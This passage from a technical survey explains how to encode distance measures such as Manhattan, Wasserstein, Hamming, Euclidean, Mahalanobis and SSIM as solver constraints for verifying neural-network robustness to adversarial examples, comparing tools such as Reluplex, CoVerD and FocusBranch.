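The mean distances cover only the finished searches. Reluplex improved on the attack by about 12 per cent on average in the Chebyshev searches, and by about 6 per cent in the Manhattan searches on the adversarially trained network. Only six Manhattan searches finished on the plain network, so Carlini and colleagues drew no conclusion from them and could evaluate the defence only under the Chebyshev distance. In the 35 Chebyshev searches that finished on both networks, adversarial training raised the mean least distance from 0.039 to 0.165, although it lowered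 the distance in seven of them.

They said the Manhattan searches were slower because the encoding added 784 ReLUs to a network that had fewer than 100, and because the attack's examples started much further away, so the binary search took more steps. The extra steps can explain only part of the gap. Over all 90 searches on the plain network, the mean starting distance was 0.063 under the Chebyshev distance and 7.551 under the Manhattan distance. Halving these ranges down to the same absolute precision of 0.001 takes about six and thirteen steps, so the Manhattan search needs roughly twice as many queries.

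Another likely reason is the size of the ball. At a Manhattan radius of 1 or more, any pixel can take every value from 0 to 1, provided the other pixels change little enough. Bound tightening that treats each input separately therefore starts from the set of all possible images and can fix few of the network's ReLUs. A Chebyshev radius of 0.06 limits every pixel to a much narrower range. In an experiment by Tjeng and colleagues with the Chebyshev distance, ignoring the box during bound tightening raised the mean solving time from 0.08 to 56 seconds. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) reports a similar difficulty in minimising the Manhattan distance by mixed-integer programming. Only the smaller MNIST networks were manageable, because the inputs had no bounds.

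The encoding with helper variables avoids the 784 added ReLUs but does not tighten these ranges by itself. A tool could compute better ranges for the first layer. If the pixel limits do not matter, a weighted sum with value z₀ at the centre ranges over the Manhattan ball from z₀ − r maxᵢ |wᵢ| to z₀ + r maxᵢ |wᵢ|, because the sum changes most when the whole budget goes to the feature with the largest absolute weight. If that pixel reaches its limit, the rest of the budget goes to the pixel with the next largest absolute weight, and so on. In the toy network at radius 0.6, this lowers the upper bound on x₁ + x₂ from 1.2 to 0.6. The user can add such ranges to the query as ordinary bounds. For later layers, the solver can compute ranges by linear programming, which takes the shared budget into account but is slower.

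Adversarial training produced the most surprising result in the table. The adversarially trained network had the same 784 added ReLUs and slightly larger starting distances, yet 64 Manhattan searches finished instead of 6. Carlini and colleagues could not explain this. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, they tested whether this network relies less on the nonlinearity of its ReLUs by counting how many switched between active and inactive on the way from the original image to the adversarial example. They found no significant difference between the networks.

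That count compares only two points, but the number of case splits depends on which ReLUs can switch anywhere in the ball. Tjeng and colleagues found that large fractions of the ReLUs in robustly trained networks could not switch anywhere in the permitted region, and that solving time depended more on the number that could switch than on the total. This may be why the trained network was easier, though nobody has checked it on these two networks. How a network was trained can affect the running time more than the choice between Chebyshev and Manhattan distance.

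### Weights and the largest changes

The helper variables extend to other distances with little extra work. If some features matter more than others, the user can give each one a price wᵢ ≥ 0 and replace the last inequality with

w₁t₁ + … + wₙtₙ ≤ r.

The proof of exactness stays the same, because a larger tᵢ still cannot lower the total. With weights, the distance can combine features measured in different units. In the toy network, if x₁ has weight 2 and x₂ has weight 3, the smallest change that makes class B tie is raising x₁ alone to 1, which gives a distance of 2. Increases and decreases can also have different weights. The user then multiplies xᵢ − cᵢ and cᵢ − xᵢ by separate weights in the two inequalities for tᵢ. A negative weight would break the encoding, since the solver could then lower the total by increasing a helper variable.

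A different extension limits the sum of the k largest changes. For k = 1 this is the Chebyshev distance, and for k = n it is the Manhattan distance. With an intermediate value such as k = 10 and a radius of 1, an attacker can turn a single pixel from black to white or change every pixel by 0.1. A Chebyshev ball that allowed the single-pixel change would contain every possible image, while a Manhattan ball would need a radius of 78.4 to allow a change of 0.1 to all 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

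Listing every set of k features would take far too many inequalities. A shorter encoding uses a threshold s and a helper variable uᵢ ≥ 0 for the part of each change that exceeds the threshold:

uᵢ ≥ xᵢ − cᵢ − s and uᵢ ≥ cᵢ − xᵢ − s for every i,

ks + u₁ + … + uₙ ≤ r.

If these inequalities hold, every change is at most s + uᵢ, so any k changes add up to at most ks plus the sum of all the uᵢ, which is at most r. Conversely, if the k largest changes add up to at most r, the solver can set s to the k-th largest change and each uᵢ to the excess over s, or to 0 if there is none. The left side of the last inequality then equals the sum of the k largest changes. For changes of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 with k = 2, s is 0.3 and the only excess is 0.2, which gives 2 × 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.8. The encoding uses n + 1 variables, one more than the Manhattan distance, and 2n + 1 inequalities, not counting the lower bounds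 on uᵢ.

### Moving brightness across an image

All the distances so far ignore where a pixel is. If a black image has one white pixel, moving that pixel one place to the right changes two pixels by 1 each, a Manhattan distance of 2. Moving it 20 places gives the same distance. The Wasserstein distance treats brightness as material to transport. It multiplies each amount by how far it moves, adds up the results, and takes the smallest total among all the ways to turn one image into the other. The Wasserstein distances for these two moves are 1 and 20.

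Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Wasserstein Smoothing*, give the standard definition as a linear program. Let πₚᵩ be the amount of brightness that moves from pixel p to pixel q, and Dₚᵩ the distance between their positions. An image x is within distance r of the original image c if some transport plan satisfies

- πₚᵩ ≥ 0 for all p and q,
- Σᵩ πₚᵩ = cₚ for every p, so that all the original brightness goes somewhere (it may stay where it is),
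- Σₚ πₚᵩ = xᵩ for every q, so that the result is the new image,
- Σₚ Σᵩ Dₚᵩ πₚᵩ ≤ r.

The distances Dₚᵩ are constants, so everything is linear. The solver need not find the optimal plan, because if any plan has a transport cost of at most r, the optimal plan does too. The same argument made the Manhattan encoding exact, and it fails in the same way if the query bounds the distance from below.

The difficulty is the number of variables. An image with 784 pixels has 784² = 614,656 ordered pairs of pixels, and each pair needs a variable. The variables for moving mass out of black pixels are all 0 and can be dropped, but a digit with 150 pixels above zero still needs 150 × 784 = 117,600.

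Levine and Feizi use a much smaller version, which they take from Ling and Okada. It lets brightness move only between pixels that share an edge. A move of five places becomes five moves of one place and costs the same, provided the distance between two pixels is the number of rows plus the number of columns between them. On a 28 by 28 grid there are 1,512 pairs of adjacent pixels, and with one variable for each direction the query needs 3,024. Writing gₚᵩ ≥ 0 for the flow from p to its neighbour q, the constraints are

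xₚ = cₚ + (total flow into p) − (total flow out of p) for every p,

Σ gₚᵩ ≤ r,

together with xₚ ≥ 0. If the user prefers straight-line distances between pixels, the small version is no longer exact, but the two costs differ by a factor of at most √2. A proof at radius r√2 in the small version therefore covers radius r for straight-line distances.

Each flow leaves one pixel and enters another, so the total brightness cannot change. Levine and Feizi scale every image to a total of 1. This is unnecessary for a single query because the original and changed images already have the same total, and scaling only changes the units of r. The fixed total rules out attacks that brighten or darken the whole image, so a classifier like the toy network, whose scores depend only on the sum of its inputs, would be robust at every transport radius. A user could allow some change in total brightness, and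 keep the constraints linear, by letting each pixel gain or lose brightness and adding a fixed amount to the distance for each unit gained or lost.

*A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* (Wegel, Assion and colleagues, 2021) adapts the small version for existing verifiers. It uses one signed number for each pair of neighbouring pixels, and the sign gives the direction of the flow. The new image is a linear function of these 1,512 numbers, so the paper folds that function into the network's first layer, which then takes flows as input instead of pixels. The Wasserstein ball becomes a Manhattan ball of flows, which any tool that verifies Manhattan balls can handle.

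A plain Manhattan ball of flows includes flows that take more brightness from a pixel than it has, so a counterexample may have negative pixel values and not be a valid image. Wegel and colleagues therefore require that no pixel falls below 0. In one example with a linear classifier, this made the radius they could prove about 1.6 times larger. The resulting region is a polyhedron, and they show that a complete verifier for polyhedra would give the exact Wasserstein distance to the nearest adversarial example.

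Their experiments, on a three-layer network and 100 MNIST images, used FROWN, an incomplete method that may fail to prove that a robust network is robust. No published study appears to have used a complete verifier with a Wasserstein ball, so the running time is unknown. The Wasserstein distance adds no case splits, but the query has about four times as many helper variables as it does for the Manhattan distance. The separate pixel ranges are probably just as loose as for the Manhattan distance, because brightness can collect in any one pixel.

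Another check takes less computation because it needs no flows. Moving an amount of brightness by at least one place lowers one pixel and raises another by at most that amount, so the Manhattan distance is at most twice the Wasserstein distance, as Levine and Feizi note. A proof for the Manhattan ball of radius 2r therefore covers the Wasserstein ball of radius r. The check may fail for a network that is robust within the Wasserstein ball, because the Manhattan ball doesn't limit how far brightness can move across the image.

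## The case for counting changed features: Hamming and mixed distances

The Manhattan and transport distances depend on the size of a change, but sometimes only the number of changes is limited. A camera may have a few faulty pixels that show any brightness, and someone filling in a form may get two answers wrong by any amount. The Hamming distance, which counts the changed features, fits such cases. An exact encoding needs one true-or-false variable per feature. The encoding's weakness is the number of combinations a solver may have to search, and most research on this distance looks for ways to avoid checking them one at a time.

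### One Boolean per feature

Let t be the largest number of features that may change. Each feature i gets a Boolean variable bᵢ, which acts as a permission to change:

bᵢ is true or xᵢ = cᵢ, for every i,

at most t of the bᵢ are true.

The feature keeps its original value if bᵢ is false and can take any value in its range, including the original, if bᵢ is true. The solver can therefore set bᵢ to true without changing the feature, which overstates the distance. As with the Manhattan encoding, this is harmless when the query sets an upper limit on the distance. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, write the Hamming distance as a sum of if-then-else terms, each equal to 0 if the feature has its original value and 1 otherwise. This sum is the exact count, so it also works when a query requires a minimum number of changes.

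For a colour image, the user has to decide what counts as one feature. Changing a pixel's red, green and blue values counts as one change if the encoding has one Boolean per pixel, but can count as three if it has one Boolean per value.

### Making the solver count

"At most t" is not yet a formula that every solver accepts. One way to write it uses only Boolean logic. Let s(i, j) mean that at least j of the first i permissions are true. A counter circuit consists of these rules:

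- If bᵢ is true, so is s(i, 1).
- If s(i−1, j) is true, so is s(i, j).
- If bᵢ and s(i−1, j) are both true, so is s(i, j+1).
- bᵢ and s(i−1, t) are never both true.

For 784 pixels and t = 5, the counter adds 3,920 Boolean variables. Once the solver has set five permissions to true, the counter's rules force the rest to be false without further search. An adder circuit instead computes the total in binary and compares it with t. It needs fewer variables when t is large, but the solver often has to fix many more permissions before it can rule anything out.

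Some SMT solvers, including Z3, also accept pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are inequalities over Booleans with true counted as 1 and false as 0. The user then writes b₁ + … + bₙ ≤ t and leaves the counting to the solver.

A solver for linear arithmetic can use numbers instead. Each bᵢ becomes a variable that must be 0 or 1, and for pixels between 0 and 1 the constraints are

−cᵢbᵢ ≤ xᵢ − cᵢ ≤ (1 − cᵢ)bᵢ for every i,

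b₁ + … + bₙ ≤ t.

When bᵢ is 0, both sides of the first line are 0, so the pixel cannot change. When bᵢ is 1, the pixel can take any value from 0 to 1. Adding −0.1bᵢ ≤ xᵢ − cᵢ ≤ 0.1bᵢ gives a mixed distance, under which at most t pixels can change, each by at most 0.1.

The constants in the constraints above must be adjusted to match the network's input range. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) found that auto_LiRPA, a widely used tool for bounding networks, reported some images as robust even though other tools had found adversarial examples for them. The tool's code for the Hamming distance assumed that every input lies between 0 and 1, but some of the networks took standardised inputs with a different range.

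### Fractions of a permission

Mixed-integer solvers usually begin by relaxing the problem, here by letting each bᵢ take any value between 0 and 1. Raising a pixel from cᵢ to xᵢ then requires bᵢ ≥ (xᵢ − cᵢ)/(1 − cᵢ), and lowering it requires bᵢ ≥ (cᵢ − xᵢ)/cᵢ. In both cases, bᵢ must be at least the fraction of the available range that the pixel has moved. For example, a pixel that starts at 0.2 needs bᵢ ≥ 0.5 to rise to 0.6 or fall to 0.1. Since the bᵢ must sum to at most t, the relaxed region is a Manhattan ball with a separate scale for each pixel and direction, cut off where pixels reach the ends of their range.

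Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, derived the same region geometrically and proved that it is the convex hull of the Hamming ball, the smallest convex region that contains the ball. No other set of linear inequalities joined by "and" can therefore fit the ball more tightly. For colour images, the share a pixel uses is the largest among its three channels.

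With inputs limited to values from −0.9 to 0.9, the toy network is robust when only one input may change, but a box query cannot prove it. The relaxed constraint is |x₁|/0.9 + |x₂|/0.9 ≤ 1, so x₁ + x₂ is at most 0.9 and class B cannot reach 1. This lets the solver prove robustness without deciding which input changes.

The relaxation cannot settle every query. Suppose a different network always gives class A a score of 0.3 and gives class B the smaller of x₁ and x₂, which a ReLU can compute as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). If only one input changes, the other stays at 0, so B scores at most 0 and A wins. But the relaxed region also contains (0.45, 0.45), with b₁ and b₂ both at 0.5, and there B scores 0.45 and beats A. To rule this point out, the solver needs a case split on b₁. If b₁ is 0, then x₁ is 0. If b₁ is 1, then b₂ must be 0, so x₂ is 0. B scores at most 0 in both cases. One split is enough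 for two inputs, but the solver may need very many for 784 pixels.

### Proving many sets of pixels at once

The user can avoid the permissions by checking a separate box for every set of t pixels. For an MNIST image, there are about 80 million boxes when t = 3 and about 2.4 trillion when t = 5. Checking 2.4 trillion boxes would take 76 years at a thousand per second.

A larger box can replace many of these. If a network is robust when 50 particular pixels all vary freely, it is also robust when any five of those 50 vary, and there are more than two million ways to choose the five. The task is then to find a collection of larger sets, called blocks, such that every set of t pixels lies inside at least one of them. Mathematicians call such a collection a covering design. Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*,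 give a small example with t = 2 and seven points, which can be labelled A to G. The blocks are:

ABC, ADF, AEG, BDG, BEF, CDE, CFG

Each of the 21 pairs of points lies in exactly one of the seven blocks, so seven proofs cover all 21 pairs.

Calzone, a verifier that Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen published in 2023, applies this idea to images. It works as follows:

1. For each block size up to 99 pixels, Calzone samples 400 sets of pixels and runs a fast box verifier called GPUPoly on them. This gives an estimate of how often a proof succeeds and how long it takes.
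2. From these estimates, it calculates a decreasing series of block sizes that should minimise the total time. The last size is t.
3. It takes a covering of the whole image with blocks of the first size from a database, and runs GPUPoly on the box for each block.
4. If GPUPoly proves a block robust, Calzone moves on. If the proof fails and the block has more than t pixels, Calzone covers that block with smaller blocks of the next size and checks those.
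5. If the proof fails for a block of exactly t pixels, Calzone passes the box to an exact mixed-integer solver. A counterexample ends the run. If no blocks remain, the network is robust.

GPUPoly can fail to prove a true claim because it uses bound propagation, which replaces each ReLU with linear upper and lower bounds. The whole procedure is still a complete verifier because its last step uses an exact solver.

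Calzone's drawback is the size of its coverings. Nobody knows the smallest covering for most combinations of image size, block size and t. Shapira and colleagues report that its coverings were about 4 times as large as the best known lower bound for t = 4 and 8.4 times for t = 5. Calzone often failed to finish a five-pixel query within five hours.

CoVerD, the successor they introduced, starts from coverings based on finite geometry, which are very efficient but exist only for certain numbers of points. CoVerD takes one with more points than the image has pixels and deletes the surplus points from every block. In the example above, deleting E, F and G leaves ABC, AD, A, BD, B, CD and C, which still cover every pair from the remaining four points. The blocks now differ in size, but there are no more of them than before. For t = 5, these coverings are 15 per cent smaller than the lower bound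 for blocks of equal size. CoVerD predicts the distribution of block sizes, so it can choose between coverings without building them. It then generates the chosen one during the run to save memory.

On fully connected and convolutional networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (greyscale images of clothes) and CIFAR-10 (small colour images), CoVerD proved robustness 2.8 times as fast as Calzone on average for t = 4 and 5.1 times as fast for t = 5. It also finished some queries with t = 6, which the Calzone experiments did not include, within 42 minutes.

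### Bounding the network over the Hamming ball

Both verifiers check more than they need to. When GPUPoly examines a block of 50 pixels, it lets all 50 change at once, although the property being checked allows only five to change. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen avoided this with a bound for linear functions over the Hamming ball. For each feature, the method computes the largest decrease that feature can cause on its own. The minimum of the function is its value at the centre minus the t largest of these decreases.

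One of their examples has three inputs between −1 and 1, a centre at (−0.3, 0, 0.65) and t = 2. The function 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 7x₃ equals 3.95 at the centre, and the inputs can lower it by 1.4, 3 and 11.55 respectively. With two changes, the minimum is 3.95 − 11.55 − 3 = −10.6. Letting all three inputs change gives −12. If a verifier used the scaled Manhattan ball without the limits on the inputs, it could apply both changes to the third input and would get −19.15. When there are many features, the parts of this ball outside the limits have almost no volume but can still make the bound much looser, so a small region does not guarantee tight bounds.

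On its own, the improved bound is too weak to prove robustness for most images. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tried it on the first 100 test images for each of eight networks, allowing any single pixel to change. Calzone had found 692 of these cases to be robust. The bound alone proved robustness in only 230 of them, all on MNIST networks.

It is much more useful inside CoVerD, where it checks each block with at most t of its pixels changed. More blocks then pass, so CoVerD can use larger ones, up to 200 pixels. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested the combination on the largest t the CoVerD study used for each network, with eight GPUs and a limit of five hours per image. The combination was 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast as CoVerD alone, with a geometric mean of 3.16. It was slower only on some images that both finished within minutes.

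The same bound can cover text. If a classifier turns each word into a list of numbers, replacing a word changes only that word's list, so the word can be treated as a pixel with many channels. The range of each number comes from the smallest box containing the lists for the original word and its permitted replacements. This box also contains points that match no word, so a robustness proof is valid for all permitted replacements, but a counterexample may not be a real sentence.

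### Branching on pixels

FocusBranch, the verifier of Deng and colleagues, can start with the whole Hamming ball and divide it only where the bound fails. With t = 5, if the bound over the whole ball fails, FocusBranch creates one subproblem for each pixel, in which that pixel may change along with at most four others. Proving one subproblem covers every set of five pixels that includes that pixel, about 15.5 billion sets for an MNIST image.

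If some of these proofs fail, FocusBranch checks pairs of pixels, but only those in which the subproblems for both pixels failed. With 20 failures among the 784 pixels, only 190 pairs remain. It continues in the same way with sets of three, four and five pixels, and a mixed-integer solver decides any set of five that is still open. The bounds usually improve as the sets grow, because each fixed pixel leaves less freedom to pick the most harmful pixels.

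FocusBranch can also begin with large sets of pixels and shrink them using covering designs, as CoVerD does. Before each run, it samples different kinds of subproblems and chooses the starting point with the lowest estimated time.

Deng and colleagues tested FocusBranch on 13 networks with 384 to 34,688 units. Six were fully connected networks for MNIST, and seven were convolutional networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used 100 images per network, or 10 for the two hardest, and left out misclassified images and those with a known adversarial example within the limit. They allowed 30 minutes per image, or an hour on the largest network. FocusBranch proved robustness in 2,799 of 3,189 cases. The counts below exclude the two hardest networks, which they tested only with t = 3.

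| Pixels that may change | Cases | CoVerD with the improved bound | FocusBranch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 849 | 782 | 839 |
| 5 | 740 | 375 | 641 |
| 6 | 646 | 131 | 367 |

The original CoVerD solved 100 of the 740 cases with five pixels. It had far less time here than in its own evaluation, which allowed five hours per image.

Part of the improvement comes from better use of the hardware. FocusBranch sends many subproblems to a GPU in one batch, and CoVerD does not. Deng and colleagues repeated the harder tests on a single GPU with all parallel processing turned off. FocusBranch still completed more proofs than CoVerD on the fully connected networks (292 against 197), but fewer on the convolutional ones (140 against 155). A unit in a convolutional layer depends on only a few pixels, so fixing one pixel elsewhere does little to tighten its bounds. The new way of branching therefore seems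 to help mainly with fully connected networks. Deng and colleagues had also trained five of those six networks against changes to a few pixels, which generally makes such proofs easier.

A more direct approach is to give the optimisation program Gurobi a mixed-integer formulation of the network and the pixel count. For t from 3 to 6, Gurobi solved none of the convolutional cases. On the fully connected networks it solved 1,245, compared with 1,599 for FocusBranch. The results for CoVerD with the improved bound on the same networks add up to 1,235. So on fully connected networks of up to about 1,500 units, a single query that included the count did as well as CoVerD, a specialised tool built on covering designs. This is encouraging for encoding the Hamming distance directly, although it doesn't establish how long an SMT solver would take.

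These verifiers all combine bound propagation with mixed-integer programming instead of using an SMT solver. But every query in the original Calzone and CoVerD is about a box, so a user could keep their coverings and run the queries with an SMT solver such as Marabou. The obstacle is the number of queries, which Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen say can reach a million for CoVerD. At one second each, a million queries would take almost 12 days. It would be more practical to use the SMT solver only for the small boxes that bound propagation leaves undecided. In the FocusBranch experiments, 92.6 per cent of the proofs needed no exact solver.

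### Binary inputs and binary weights

The Hamming distance is much simpler when every input feature is either 0 or 1, because the only possible change is a flip. The Manhattan distance then equals the number of flips, and so does the square of the Euclidean distance. The Chebyshev distance is 0 for the original input and 1 for every other input, so it is the same for one flip as for a hundred.

No permissions are necessary either. A feature that starts at 0 contributes xᵢ to the distance, and a feature that starts at 1 contributes 1 − xᵢ. For the original input (0, 1, 1), a limit of one flip is the single inequality

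x₁ + (1 − x₂) + (1 − x₃) ≤ 1.

The network itself can be similarly simple. In a binarised network, the weights are −1 or 1, and the activation function is the sign function, which gives −1 for a negative number and 1 otherwise. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2020) cites results that these networks run up to 58 times faster and use up to 32 times less memory than ordinary networks, which makes them attractive for small devices.

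A unit in such a network counts the inputs that agree with their weights and compares that count with a fixed number. Suppose it has ten inputs, each −1 or 1. Each input that agrees adds 1 to the sum, and each of the others subtracts 1. If *a* inputs agree, the sum is *a* − (10 − *a*) = 2*a* − 10, so the unit outputs 1 exactly when at least five inputs agree. Normalising the sum before applying the sign function moves this threshold and can reverse the comparison, but the unit still compares a count with a fixed number. The same counter circuits can therefore encode both the network and the Hamming distance. The whole query then consists of true-or-false variables, so a SAT solver, which handles only such variables, can decide it without arithmetic on real numbers.

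This works only if every layer except the output layer is binarised. Many practical designs keep some ordinary layers, and Amir and colleagues point out that these do not translate readily into a SAT formula. They extended Marabou to handle the sign function alongside ReLUs. Each sign constraint has one variable for its input and one for its output. If their current values violate the constraint, the solver corrects the output. If that does not lead to a solution, it splits the problem into one case with a negative input and output −1, and another with a non-negative input and output 1. Tighter bounds on the input can make the split unnecessary, as they can for a ReLU.

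The user can also count changed features in an ordinary network with sign constraints. For each feature, the user adds a free variable z and sets f = sign(z). Since f is then either −1 or 1, (1 + f)/2 is a 0–1 variable that can indicate whether the feature may change. The remaining constraints are linear. An MNIST image needs 784 of these sign constraints, each of which may require a case split, so this encoding is probably practical only for inputs with far fewer features.

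### Tables with numbers and categories

Tables of personal or medical data often have only a few dozen columns. For 20 features and t = 3, the complete list of boxes has only 1,140 entries. Counting changes also gives answers that people can use. Izza and Marques-Silva connect the Hamming distance to contrastive explanations, which identify features whose values would have to change to change the classifier's answer. They prove that if changing some set of t features can alter the prediction, an adversarial example exists within Hamming distance t, and that the features changed in any such example form a set that can alter the prediction. The smallest Hamming distance to another class is therefore the size of the smallest contrastive explanation. If a bank's classifier rejects an applicant and that distance is 2, correcting any single answer would not have changed the decision.

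However, a plain count treats a pay rise of one pound like a pay rise of a million. A mixed distance can measure numerical features by size and count changes only for categories, such as type of employment. Classifiers usually represent a category by several inputs, one for each possible value, of which exactly one is 1 and the rest are 0. If oᵢ is the input for the original value of categorical feature i, the feature contributes 1 − oᵢ, which is 0 if the category stays the same and 1 if it changes. The whole distance is then

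Σ mᵢ/Rᵢ over the numerical features + Σ (1 − oᵢ) over the categorical features ≤ r.

Here Rᵢ is the width of the feature's range, and mᵢ is a helper variable at least as large as the change, as in the Manhattan encoding. If incomes in the data span 100,000 pounds, a rise of 20,000 adds 0.2 to the distance, while a move from employment to self-employment adds 1. The user can add weights if a change of category should count for less than a move across the whole income range. Applying the Manhattan distance directly to the classifier's inputs would count each change of category as 2, because one input falls from 1 to 0 and another rises from 0 to 1.

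The query must also constrain each category input to be 0 or 1 and the inputs for one feature to add up to 1. Otherwise, the solver could return an applicant who is 60 per cent employed and 40 per cent retired. These constraints require case splits, but only one per category.

MACE, which Karimi, Barthe and colleagues presented in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (2020), uses an SMT solver in this way to find the smallest change to a person's data that would have led to a different decision. This is the same mathematical problem as finding the nearest adversarial example. MACE writes the classifier, the distance and any further conditions, such as that a person's age cannot fall, as logical formulas. The solver then looks for an input with a different prediction within a given distance, and MACE narrows down the smallest such distance by binary search,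 as Carlini and colleagues did with Reluplex. The Hamming distance is a whole number, so with 20 features five queries are enough to find the exact minimum.

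## The case for nonlinear arithmetic: Euclidean, Mahalanobis and structural similarity

Linear inequalities and counting cannot describe a Euclidean ball exactly, because its surface is curved. But the ball is the natural region for normally distributed noise that affects every pixel independently, since such noise is equally likely to push an image in any direction. *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (2020) also treats the Euclidean distance as important for changes that people cannot see, and reports that many of the best-scaling verification tools do not support it. An exact encoding needs products of variables, and general solvers for nonlinear real arithmetic are slow. However, the Euclidean and Mahalanobis balls each need only one convex quadratic inequality, which is about as simple as a nonlinear constraint can be.

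### A quadratic inequality without a square root

The definition of the Euclidean distance contains a square root, but the query does not need one. The distance and the radius are both at least zero, so squaring both sides leaves the condition unchanged:

(x₁ − c₁)² + … + (xₙ − cₙ)² ≤ r².

For an MNIST image this is one inequality with 784 squares. The user can also enter r² directly, which helps when r is irrational. In the toy network, the class can first change at a Euclidean distance of 1/√2, whose square is 0.5.

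Some solvers require each product to be in its own constraint. The user then introduces a helper variable sᵢ for each square and requires the sum of the sᵢ to be at most r². As with the Manhattan distance, a helper variable may be larger than the term it replaces but not smaller, so sᵢ ≥ (xᵢ − cᵢ)² is enough. This inequality is easier for a solver than an equality, because the points on or above a parabola form a convex region and the parabola itself does not.

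As with the Manhattan distance, separate input ranges are a poor start for bound tightening. In the toy network at radius 0.6, the true maximum of x₁ + x₂ is 0.6√2, or about 0.849, not the 1.2 that they allow. In general, a weighted sum with value z₀ at the centre ranges over the ball from

z₀ − r√(w₁² + … + wₙ²) to z₀ + r√(w₁² + … + wₙ²),

if no input reaches the end of its own range first. The user can compute these limits for every unit in the first hidden layer and add them to the query as ordinary bounds. In the toy network, that alone proves robustness at radius 0.6.

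### Features that vary together

The Euclidean distance treats all directions alike. In many data sets, however, some features rise and fall together, such as a person's height and weight, and a change that breaks this pattern is more unusual than one that follows it. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account through the covariance matrix S, which records how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair varies together. The ball is

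(x − c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − c) ≤ r².

Suppose two features each have a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. Raising both by 1 gives a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.05. Raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 gives about 3.16, although the Euclidean distance is the same in both cases.

A linear change of variables turns this ball into a Euclidean one. Standard software can factor the covariance matrix as S = LLᵀ, with L triangular. If x = c + Lu, the condition becomes u₁² + … + uₙ² ≤ r². The query can include the linear equations x = c + Lu, or the user can fold them into the first layer of the network, which then takes u as its input, but folding them in changes the simple bounds on each pixel into inequalities that involve many components of u.

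If the two inputs of the toy network had the covariances from the example, the smallest Mahalanobis distance to a tie would be about 0.53, compared with 0.707 under the Euclidean distance. The network adds its inputs, so changes that follow the pattern in the data also favor class B.

S is often impossible to invert for image data. The corner pixels of MNIST images are nearly always 0, and a pixel that never varies has a variance of 0. The form x = c + Lu still works and keeps such pixels fixed. To let them change, the user can add a small constant to every variance.

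### Structural similarity against a fixed image

The structural similarity index (SSIM) is a measure of how alike two images look. It compares their brightness, their contrast and the pattern of light and dark, and it equals 1 only when the images are identical. Let m and v be the mean and variance of the pixels in x, m₀ and v₀ those of the original image c, and k the covariance between the two images. Then

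SSIM = (2m₀m + C₁)(2k + C₂) / [(m² + m₀² + C₁)(v + v₀ + C₂)],

where C₁ and C₂ are small positive constants that prevent division by zero.

Because c is fixed, m₀ and v₀ are constants. The mean m is linear in x, and so is k, which equals the sum of (cᵢ − m₀)xᵢ divided by n. The variance v is quadratic. The denominator is always positive, so the condition that SSIM is at least some threshold q is equivalent to

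q(m² + m₀² + C₁)(v + v₀ + C₂) ≤ (2m₀m + C₁)(2k + C₂).

The left side is a product of two quadratic expressions, so it has degree four. Unlike the squared Euclidean distance, it contains terms that multiply each pixel by the others.

The region need not be convex. Suppose the original image has two pixels, both 0.1, and the constants have their usual values, C₁ = 0.0001 and C₂ = 0.0009. The images (0.16, 0.04) and (0.98, 0.98) both score about 0.20, but the image halfway between them, (0.57, 0.51), scores 0.18. At a threshold of 0.2, the region contains the first two images but not the one halfway between them. Such a low threshold would be useless in practice. At thresholds close to 1, the region shrinks around the original image and becomes convex, but a solver has no simple way to detect this from the polynomial.

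The formula has a structure that makes it easier to handle. SSIM is a product of a brightness factor, (2m₀m + C₁)/(m² + m₀² + C₁), and a pattern factor, (2k + C₂)/(v + v₀ + C₂). Neither can exceed 1, and the brightness factor is positive for ordinary pixel values. If SSIM is at least q, both factors are therefore at least q. The condition on brightness limits m to an interval, which takes two linear inequalities. The condition on pattern is

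q(v + v₀ + C₂) ≤ 2k + C₂,

a single convex quadratic inequality. A proof of robustness over this larger region covers the whole SSIM region. In the other direction, SSIM is at least q whenever both factors are at least √q, so a counterexample that meets the stricter limits is genuine. For q = 0.9, the two queries use limits of 0.9 and about 0.949.

Image software usually computes SSIM in many small windows and takes the average. Clearing all the denominators in that average at once would produce a polynomial of very high degree. A user can instead give each window its own score variable and constrain the average of the scores, which adds one nonconvex constraint per window. Requiring every window to pass the threshold separately is stricter than constraining the average, but it allows the convex approximation above.

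There seems to be no published SMT query with an SSIM constraint. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) states that its method, which checks a finite grid of inputs instead of using an SMT solver, could be adapted to SSIM. The paper assumes that distances obey the triangle inequality, but 1 − SSIM does not, so the adaptation would take some care.

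### How general nonlinear solvers work

Cylindrical algebraic decomposition is the classic complete method for polynomial constraints. It divides space into cells on which no polynomial in the formula changes sign, so testing one sample point per cell is enough to decide whether the formula is satisfiable. It finds the cells by removing the variables one at a time. Each removal produces new polynomials in the remaining variables, whose roots mark where the arrangement of the original polynomials' roots can change, such as where two curves cross. When one variable is left, the method finds the roots of the remaining polynomials, then adds the other variables back one at a time to build the cells.

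For the toy network at radius 0.6, the polynomials describe the circle x₁² + x₂² = 0.36 and the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. The line misses the circle, so only the ends of the circle, at x₁ = −0.6 and x₁ = 0.6, divide the x₁ axis, giving three intervals and two points. Over these five parts, from left to right, the circle and the line cut the plane into 3, 5, 7, 5 and 3 cells. None of the 23 cells lies both inside the circle and beyond the line, so the query is unsatisfiable.

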